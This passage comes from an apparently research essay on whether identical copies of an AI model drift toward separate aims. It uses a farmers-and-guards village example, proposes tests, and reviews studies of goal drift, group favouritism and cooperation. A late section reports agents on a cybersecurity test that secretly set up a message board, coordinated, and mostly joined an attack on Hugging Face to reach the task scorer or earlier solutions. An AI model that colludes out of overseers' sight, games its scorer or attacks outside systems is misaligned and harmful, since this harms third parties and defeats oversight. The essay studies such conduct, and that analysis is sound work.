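Only three of the five farmers should move, since a fourth move would lower the village's value by 1 and a fifth would lower it by another 1. Copies of one model may find it hard to decide which three. If all five reason identically and move, the village has ten guards, no farmers and a value of 0. If each farmer instead moves with the same probability, without knowing what the others will do, the best probability is about 0.4, which gives an average value of about 1.63. On average only two farmers then move, and exactly three move in 23% of cases. Some farmers in a perfectly loyal village will therefore stay when they should have moved. The experimenter can avoid this problem by naming the three farmers that should move, or by approaching one farmer after two others have gone.

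A farmer may also stay in its field during a raid because of its prompt, such as Project Sid's instruction to keep the same subgoal. Unclear wording can have a similar effect. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models take over a share portfolio from an agent that had strayed from its assigned goal. GPT-5-mini struggled to return fully to that goal until the prompt made clear that the budget it had to use included the shares it already held. Before that change, an observer might have thought the model was attached to the old shares.

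Lack of information is another possible reason. In *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982), several managers supply inputs to a joint product, and the scarcest input limits the output, much as in the village. Each manager knows only its own supply. Whatever it holds back has some value to the team in another use, though less than in joint production if all the inputs are available. Arrow shows that the best rule is for every manager to contribute up to a common ceiling x* and keep the rest.

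Suppose there are two managers, one with seed and one with tools. Each supply is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1, and a unit held back is worth 0.25. Raising the ceiling adds output only if both supplies exceed it, which happens with probability (1 − x*)². It costs 0.25 for each manager whose supply exceeds it. At the best ceiling these balance:

(1 − x*)² = 0.25(1 − x*) + 0.25(1 − x*),

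so x* = 0.5. A manager with 0.9 units contributes 0.5 and keeps 0.4. If the other manager also has 0.9, the team gets 0.7, although it could have had 0.9. An observer who could see both stores might accuse the managers of favouring their own sidelines. In fact they share one aim and follow the best rule available to people who cannot see each other's supplies. Before drawing any conclusion from a farmer that stays, the experimenter should check that it knows about the raiders and about the new need for guards.

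A well-informed farmer can also keep farming out of inertia. The agents that Arike and colleagues studied were generally better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones. Menon and colleagues found the same pattern in several newer models, which put new money into the right shares but held on to the old ones. Attachment to the old shares is an unlikely explanation, because the models put the new money elsewhere. In the village, the experimenter could give each farmer an extra hour of work per day. A farmer that spends the extra hour on guard duty but never cuts back on farming is probably showing inertia, while one that plants more crops may value farming.

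*Instrumental Choices* (2026) points out that a behaviour can serve an agent's goal even if the model didn't produce it for that reason. The behaviour could come from a misunderstood instruction, sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, or an association from training. The paper proposes running matched versions of a task that vary one feature at a time, such as the clarity of the instructions, the stakes or the usefulness of the behaviour. For the villagers, this means running the raid with and without the instruction to keep the subgoal, and with and without a clear statement of how many guards the village needs.

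### Are roles only means?

One reason to treat roles as only means to a shared aim is that copies of a model have the same weights, and so the same trained values. In a village like Altera's, they also receive the same community goal. An agent's occupation exists only as text in its memory, and that text often includes the occupation's purpose. An agent that farms to feed the village, as in Project Sid, has a reason to stop when the village needs something else more. *Project Sid* also acknowledges that its agents lack robust innate drives such as survival or curiosity, so it is hard to see where a private aim would come from. On this view, the farmer would do exactly what the guard does if it had the guard's memory and surroundings.

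This argument shows less than it seems to, because identical weights don't guarantee a common aim when the inputs differ. Arike and colleagues gave opposing aims to agents running on the same models, telling some to maximize profits and others to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. If one sentence in a prompt can give copies different aims, a long record of farming in one agent's memory might do so too. A defender could reply that all the agents shared a deeper aim of following instructions, but an aim that broad would fit almost any behaviour in the village.

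### Can a subgoal become an aim?

The opposite position is that a subgoal pursued for long enough works as an aim, whatever its origin. Someone who takes up running to lose weight may keep running after losing it, and the running is then no longer only a means. If a farmer farms when it knows this harms the village, accepts losses to continue and finds new ways to farm, calling farming a subgoal no longer helps predict what the farmer will do. Arike and colleagues call it "intrinsification" when a system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent objective.

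Researchers looked for early signs of a changed aim by telling agents to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards cutting emissions. The agents were supposed to notice when the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they failed to switch, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly strayed even after 64 simulated quarters. In a version with added pressure towards profit, GPT-4o mini was asked for its goal at the end and usually gave one that did not match its original instructions.

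A further experiment makes these results look more like habit. Arike and colleagues replaced everything the agent had said and done in the temporary phase with a meaningless sentence of random strings. The more of these nonsense replies an agent had in its history, the worse it tended to pursue its goal afterwards. The model was probably continuing the pattern in its history rather than pursuing a new aim of writing nonsense, and it may have done the same with a long history of buying profitable shares. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini's statements about its goal don't show whether it had acquired a new aim, because a model can infer a goal from the record of its past trades.

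Origin still seems to me irrelevant to the definition of an aim, but duration is poor evidence of one. An agent that has farmed for a thousand steps may have farming as an aim or may only have a long record of farming. Pursuing farming in unfamiliar ways and giving up something for it would count in favour of an aim.

### When the whole village changes

Farmers and guards could also continue to share an aim as it drifts away from the one the model shows when an experimenter tests it alone. Suppose that after several raids all ten villagers put safety above food. When the raiders leave, the value of the village is min(f, g) again, and moving three of the eight guards back to farming would raise it from 2 to 5. Instead, all ten villagers agree to keep the eight guards. A new copy of the model with no history, given the same facts, would recommend five farmers and five guards.

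This could happen much as collective bias arises in the naming games. Each villager reads its neighbours' worries about raiders and repeats them, adding to what the others read. An experimenter who only compared farmers with guards would find perfect agreement and might conclude that nothing had changed. To detect the shift, the experimenter would have to compare the villagers with a copy from outside the village.

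### Four tests

**Reallocation after a shock.** The experimenter introduces the raiders, removes any instruction to keep a subgoal, and tells three named farmers how much the village would gain if they became guards. If they move, they don't value farming itself more than that gain. If they refuse, the reason is probably not poor information or difficulty choosing who should move, but it could still be habit. The experimenter should then remove the raiders and see whether the extra guards return to the fields. If the village has come to value safety more, the farmers will become guards but won't go back to farming once the raiders are gone.

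**Exchanging two agents' memories.** The experimenter swaps the memories of a farmer and a guard, as could be done with the El Farol agents' notes, but leaves their names, prompts, tools and places unchanged. This tests whether memory sustains their roles. The swap alone is weak evidence about aims, because an aim recorded in memory would transfer along with the job. It is more useful if the raiders arrive afterwards, because the experimenter can then see whether resistance to moving has also passed from one agent to the other.

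Menon and colleagues ran a similar test when they gave newer models the trading history of GPT-4o-mini, which had strayed from its goal. Many of the newer models strayed too, although they had kept to the goal when given their own histories. Models can evidently pick up behaviour from a history, but the result doesn't show whether they adopted a different aim or continued a pattern. Swapping only the sentence that states the current subgoal in one run, and only the record of past actions in another, would help to distinguish these explanations.

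**A choice between the role and the group.** While the village still has five farmers and five guards and the raiders are near, a farmer gets enough wood for either a barn or a wall. The barn does the work of one extra farmer and the wall that of one extra guard. The barn adds nothing, since min(6, 5/4) is still 1.25, while the wall raises the value to 1.5. Both take the same amount of unfamiliar work, so inertia would not explain choosing the barn. A farmer that knows these numbers and still builds the barn is putting farming ahead of the village's value.

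A guard should face the same choice. If it also builds the barn, the model may have misread the numbers or may favour barns whatever its role, and we can't infer anything about the farmer's role from its choice. The villagers should not earn a share of the output, because a farmer that wanted only pay would then build the wall. The choice should also come up as part of ordinary village life, since *Instrumental Choices* warns that models can recognise a test and act differently in it.

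To show that a character has a different aim and not just a different role, its behaviour must harm the group. In one of Altera's experiments, a chef had to divide a limited supply of food among four hungry characters who differed in how they felt about the chef. It gave more to those it thought valued it most. Feeding any of them served the task, so this favouritism is weak evidence of a separate aim. It would have been stronger evidence if the least friendly character had been the hungriest.

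A farmer can also favour its role in what it reports. Groves notes that a manager whose pay depends on one part of an organization may gain by sending false information to the head. An experimenter could ask farmers and guards with the same information how many raiders are near. If farming has become an aim, the farmers have a reason to give a lower number.

An experimenter can erase everything the agents have stored and test them again. If a farmer and a guard then have the same prompt, surroundings and tools, they can differ only by chance. Their earlier difference will disappear whether it was a role, a habit or an aim, so this result doesn't show that the farmer never had an aim of its own. If the agents keep their jobs after their memory is erased, something in their prompts or surroundings must be responsible.

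Clearing is more informative about a shift in the whole village. The experimenter should test one cleared agent alone and return another to its neighbours. If the agent tested alone recommends five farmers and five guards in peacetime, but the returned agent soon recommends eight guards again, the returned agent is picking up that preference from its neighbours.

The predictions below assume that the village's shift is towards safety. The last column adds habit, the explanation most easily confused with an aim.

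| Test | Roles are only means | Farming has become an aim | The whole village has shifted | Farming is only a habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | The named farmers move, and return after the raid | The farmers resist moving | The farmers move, but nobody wants to return | The farmers keep farming |
| Exchange of memories, then a shock | Jobs may change hands, but both agents do what the village needs | Resistance follows the farmer's memory | Both agents still put safety first | Farming follows the farmer's memory |
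| Barn or wall | Both build whichever helps the village | The farmer builds the barn, the guard the wall | Both build the wall, even in peacetime | Both build the wall during a raid |
| Cleared memory | Jobs may change, but the aim stays the same | Resistance disappears | An agent tested alone no longer puts safety first | Farming stops unless the surroundings prompt it |

Only the choice between building the barn and building the wall clearly separates an aim from a habit. A farmer that refuses to leave its field but builds the wall is probably staying there out of habit. If it refuses to leave, builds the barn and plays down the raid when others ask, then the aim of farming explains its choices better than the aim of helping the village.

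## Whether the aims of copies have been seen to diverge

In *Project Sid*, the villagers' subgoals served the one goal that Altera supplied, and their occupations changed when that goal changed, as one would expect if farming and guarding were only means to it. But the prompt asked for subgoals that served the goal, so a farmer that had come to value farming for its own sake would still have written that it farmed to feed the village. Farming also never conflicted with the good of the village, and nobody has yet made a villager choose between the two. The villages are good evidence of a division of labour, but they could hardly have shown whether the villagers' aims diverged.

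Some agents in Project Sid, such as the priests and the influencers, wanted different things, but Altera had written those differences into their prompts. Altera had also made some agents introverted, and these formed fewer connections in a simulation of fifty agents that lasted more than four hours.

Another of Altera's experiments shows that copies can get very different results without having different aims. Twenty-five agents had the same instruction, to explore and gather items, and started too far apart to meet. After 30 minutes they had collected 17 different items on average. Some had fewer than five and the best had 30 to 40, mainly because some had started in richer places than others. Judged by inventories alone, this difference could be mistaken for a difference in ambition.

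### Disagreement within a population and between populations

If copies adopt aims from their roles, members of the same village should come to disagree, with farmers putting food first and guards putting safety first. If a whole village's aims shift together, its members should agree with one another but disagree with a village of the same model that had a different history.

These two patterns can look identical when an experimenter pools all the agents. Suppose each agent in two villages of ten receives a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it puts safety before food. The total variance of the scores splits into two parts:

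total variance = variance of the village averages + average variance inside the villages.

| Scores in each village | Variance between villages | Variance within villages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents at 8 in one village, ten at 2 in the other | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Five agents at 8 and five at 2 in both villages | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Most experiments report one average per run, which can show disagreement between populations but not within them. Differences between a few small populations may also be due to chance, as they were in the small naming-game groups.

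### Cooperation that took hold in some runs

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports the best-known early result of this kind. In each run, twelve copies of one model played a donor game for twelve rounds. Every agent began with 10 units of a resource. In each round the program paired the agents, one of each pair chose how much to give, and the other received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could not expect its partner to repay it. The donor could see what its partner had given in the previous round, and what that partner's recipient had given before that, going back at most three rounds.

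Each agent wrote itself a strategy before playing. After the game, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations. Agents would end each game with 10 units if nobody ever gave anything, and with 30,720 on average if everyone always gave everything.

Vallinder and Hughes simulated five populations of each of three models. Cooperation developed in three of the five Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations and failed in the other two. All five GPT-4o populations became slightly poorer over the generations, and several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations improved before collapsing.

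The two Claude populations that failed started with average donations of 44% and 47%, while the three that succeeded started at 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs to start above some threshold of generosity to succeed. Five runs are weak evidence for this. If early generosity made no difference, there would still be a one in ten chance that the two least generous starts were the two failures.

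In a second version, donors could spend units to take twice as many away from their partner. Claude agents did this in 0.06% of encounters and tended to end up richer than they did without the option. Gemini agents did it in 14.29% and ended up much poorer.

Populations of the same model diverged, and the initial difference between them came from chance in how the model worded its first strategies. The experimenters also contributed to the difference by removing the poorer half of each generation. The generous and stingy populations may still have had the same aim, since the prompt told every agent in every run to maximize the units it held at the end. An agent with that aim does well to give generously where others reward generosity, and to give little where they don't.

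Moving an agent from a generous population into a stingy one could test whether its generosity is an aim or a means. Generosity would look more like an aim if the agent kept giving after learning that nobody rewarded giving. If it soon gave as little as its new neighbours, generosity was a means.

The prompt also shows how copies can have conflicting interests before they interact and without differing in values. All twelve agents are told to maximize the units "you" have, and "you" refers to a different agent in each prompt. In the terms of team theory, the agents don't share a payoff, although their prompts are almost the same.

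### Loyalties that follow what agents have seen

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) comes closer to measuring what interaction adds. The study covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, one model at a time. In the basic design, eight agents formed two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Every division went into the logs of the agents involved. Chen then gave each agent separate test decisions, varying what the agent could see from one to the next.

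Favouritism is the number of points an agent gives to a member of its own group minus the number it gives to a member of the other. Two comparisons separate its sources:

- label effect = favouritism with group names shown and no history − favouritism with neither
- history effect = favouritism with names and history − favouritism with names and no history

The history effect helps distinguish loyalty from an artefact of the prompt. In earlier studies of this kind, agents divided points between two others and could keep none. Under those conditions, GPT-4.1 mini had a label effect of 6.23 points and almost no history effect. When agents could keep points for themselves, the label effect fell to 1.84 and the history effect rose to 3.77. Part of the original result depended on one sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way. When Chen deleted that sentence, the share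 of agents giving all ten points to one side fell from more than half to a quarter.

With points at stake, history had a positive effect on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, and for 11 of them the effect was roughly 3.5 to 8 points. The effect grew with the number of rounds and extended to strangers with the right group name. GPT-5.6 Terra had a label effect of 2.25 and a history effect of 7.75, which add up to the full 10 points. A small initial leaning towards the agent's own group probably grew as agents saw others act on it and did the same.

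Chen also replaced the agents' histories with three invented ones. In the first, each group favoured itself; in the second, everyone split the points evenly; and in the third, the agent's own group favoured the other. The last three columns give favouritism after each of these histories, with the group names hidden in the test.

| Model | Label effect | History effect | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other |
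|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.84 | 3.77 | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.25 | 7.75 | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01 | 0.07 | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.73 | 4.45 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

Agents favoured whichever group they had seen fellow members favour, even if it was the other group. GPT-6 Astra also took sides after being shown an invented history of favouritism. In its own societies it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but every copy there began with an even split, so it had only ever seen even splits. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, because it copied generosity towards the other group much more readily than favouritism towards its own. This suggests that training made it reluctant to take sides.

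When Chen hid the group names, some favouritism remained, but the agents still recognized one another's handles. When Chen replaced the handles as well, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Earlier researchers had interpreted the favouritism that remained after hiding the names as a lasting bias.

An invented history can't show whether a loyalty has become an aim, because it replaces the agent's memory and so removes any aim stored there. Chen's tests of change are more informative because they kept the ten real rounds in each agent's log and added new events. In one test, two members of the agent's own group persecuted it for five rounds while the rest went along. With 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agent then gave far less to group members who had played no direct part. With 14 of the 15, between 92% and 100% of agents gave up three of their ten points to leave,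 compared with almost none in undisturbed societies.

In another test, the log recorded that the agent had joined a different group. On 14 models, the agent then favoured strangers from the new group over strangers from the old one. The difference was 9.8 points for GPT-5.6 Terra, though most Terra agents still said they preferred their old group. Agents on some other models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, kept rewarding old companions who had been good to them but treated strangers from the old group as outsiders.

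If loyalty had become an aim, it should have resisted these changes more. The results fit agents that apply one rule, roughly "treat people as those around you treat them, unless they have earned something else", to different logs. Within a single society, Blue agents favour Blue and Gold agents favour Gold, so copies in the same population work toward different outcomes. On this reading, they do so while following the same rule, as two callers do under Lewis's telephone rule.

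Chen also assigned the groups and required every agent to divide points between them in every round, so these experiments don't show copies forming factions without assigned identities. Chen mentions earlier simulations in which Piao and colleagues reported spontaneous polarization and Lee reported self-reinforcing trust within groups, but says that neither separated the effect of labels from the effect of history. Chen reduces each society to one number, so the results don't show whether some members of a group became more loyal than others.

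The effect sizes call for some caution. Rewording the prompt as plain prose removed the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini (from 3.77 to −0.10), and only the nine strongest models kept an effect above 2 points under every wording. In the tests of change, agents had also built up their histories in the version of the game where they could not keep any points. That version encourages favouritism, so their histories contained more of it to copy than if they had been able to keep points.

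### Values and identities supplied in the prompt

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) measured whether agents given personas with assigned values changed those values over simulated conversations. It compared each persona's position in its first two conversations with its position over the whole record. With GPT-4o, 1.9% of personas drifted by a strict criterion and 0.8% by a lenient one. This suggests conversation alone rarely changes the values an agent expresses. The method may miss some drift because the whole record includes the first two conversations.

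The population's overall values still differed from what its designers had intended. Personas assigned a balance between "survival" values, such as security, and "self-expression" values, such as tolerance, often scored closer to survival after repeated conversations. Few personas moved much after their first two conversations, so most of this difference was probably present from the start, in how the model plays a balanced character, and could be mistaken for drift.

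*Truth or Tribe* (2026) also studied favouritism with personas, on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. It gave agents the same wrong answer from either a member of their own group or an outsider, and checked which source they were more likely to accept it from. It then removed the persona descriptions and kept the opinions. This is a good control for the effect of an identity on judgement, but the identity came from the prompt, so the result does not show whether copies form groups of their own.

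*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) defines factions by two conditions. Agents must direct more positive interaction towards others with the same label, and the network of interactions must also split into communities that match the labels. If farmers agreed with farmers slightly more often than with guards, but everyone still worked with everyone, the village would meet only the first condition and have no factions. The agents in these experiments shared a goal and had no individual rewards, but the groups mixed several model families, so their members differed before they met. The same measure, with occupations as labels, could show whether farmers and guards in a one-model village had become separate camps.

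Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, has a similar limitation. Its agents run on different models, and their human owners give them different instructions. If two agents disagree about what agents should want, it may be because of their different prompts or weights.

### Agents on an unauthorized message board

The largest recorded case of near-identical agents working together arose after OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills, in July 2026. Each had its own task and was supposed to work alone. Some found a way to leave one another messages, and many later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to study the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's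 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

The agents involved in the attack were almost a one-model population, with about 95% running on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol agents made up a slightly larger share of the agents that had used the board, at about 10% of the transcripts OpenAI selected by searching for board use. Sol agents may have been less inclined to join the attack, or they may just have been running at other times.

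Many agents took on particular "lanes" of work, a few coordinated, and others recruited volunteers for experiments. The most active early coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was running. It had the same task as the agent that had started the board but far more of its budget left, so the founder passed on its notes and let it take over. Remaining budget, rather than a difference in aims, seems to have decided which agent led.

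The agents also developed a shared habit of setting up personal mailboxes on the board. Nobody used the first one. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of that attempt, made a mailbox because the board was getting crowded, and asked others to reply there. The practice spread, and at least one agent explicitly copied it after looking at another's mailbox. Mailboxes were useful, so the convention was not purely arbitrary, but it shows a habit spreading among mostly identical agents outside a designed game.

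About 500 of the agents that used the board stayed out of the attack, but this is poor evidence of a moral split. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined, so at most about 53 did not. Most of the other 450 or so that stayed out had probably finished before the attack or arrived too late to take part, although METR does not classify their reasons.

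At least one agent judged the activity malicious and decided to keep away from it. Another refused to do anything that might disrupt Hugging Face's machines, but carried on with other parts of the attack. METR reports that many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and that ethical doubts very rarely limited what they did. Its check of whether agents recognized this covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, so the number of refusals is unknown. One refusal among hundreds of near-identical agents shows that copies can choose differently, but not that the agent had acquired a different aim, because the model may refuse some fraction of the time whatever has happened before.

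The agents mostly joined for the same reasons. METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, each of which could have several motives. It found that 97 hoped to learn about or reach the program that scored their tasks, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. METR did not check these classifications in detail and warns that the AI agents it relied on were often unreliable.

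Some agents went further and risked failing their own task to obtain information for others. One agreed to end its run early although it had a very large budget left. Another planned an experiment for the group but cancelled it minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its own task too great for the benefit. The first agent believed that it had already spoiled its chances, reasoning "Our own utility maybe already near zero", while the second still expected to pass. Both choices fit the rule of helping others when it does little harm to the agent's own task, so they don't show that one agent was loyal and the other selfish.

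This willingness to help may not have come from the message board. One researcher told METR that these agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases. Recruiters also sought out and pressured agents with little budget left, so the volunteers were not a random sample.

The agents' rush to join the attack resembles what happens when raiders arrive in the hypothetical village. When one agent announced a discovery that seemed to help everyone, agents left their other projects, and the share taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. They apparently weren't attached to their earlier roles, which supports the view that the roles were means to an end. This evidence is weak, because most agents had held those roles for a few days at most and expected the new work to help with their own tasks too.

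It is less clear whether the whole group's aims had shifted. Agents came to speak of a "collective", and one reasoned, "We should obey collective." But many were already looking for ways to cheat on impossible tasks when they found the board. To measure the effect of interaction, METR would have had to give a fresh copy the same facts and see what it chose, but OpenAI had deactivated the research model, so METR could not query it.

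### Which of the four tests are missing

Nobody appears to have run any of the four tests on copies that had taken up different roles without being assigned them. Searches may have missed an unpublished or obscure attempt, but the better-known studies include only partial substitutes for these tests.

The July incident is the closest case to a reallocation after a shock. Nobody chose the shock, named the agents that should move, or removed the shock to see whether they moved back. A controlled version would also need some agents whose own task would not benefit from the new project.

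Nobody appears to have swapped the memories of two copies with different occupations and then made them choose. The closest studies are Menon and colleagues', which used borrowed trading histories, and Chen's, which used invented ones, but neither started with agents in two different roles, such as a farmer and a guard.

The evidence also seems to lack a case in which an agent had to choose directly between its role and the group. The agents that risked their tasks in July were choosing between the group and an assigned task, not a role they had grown into, and their beliefs about their own chances differed too much for a fair comparison.

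The cleared-memory test has the closest substitute, which is Chen's set of decisions made without a history. Most of the favouritism disappeared when agents decided without their logs. But Chen didn't return cleared agents to their old neighbours to see whether the loyalty came back, and those agents had no occupations.

*ValueFlow* (2026) provides a way to measure agents' values before and after such a test. It asks ten yes-or-no questions about each of 56 human values, and a language model scores the answers to rate each agent from 0 to 10 on every value. It can repeat the measurement each time an agent acts. An experimenter could question thirty identical villagers before they met, again once they had settled into occupations, and again after clearing their memories. Running several villages would separate disagreement between farmers and guards from disagreement between whole villages.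 The experimenter would also need to question each agent more than once at every stage, because copies that give slightly different answers by chance could otherwise seem to have grown apart.
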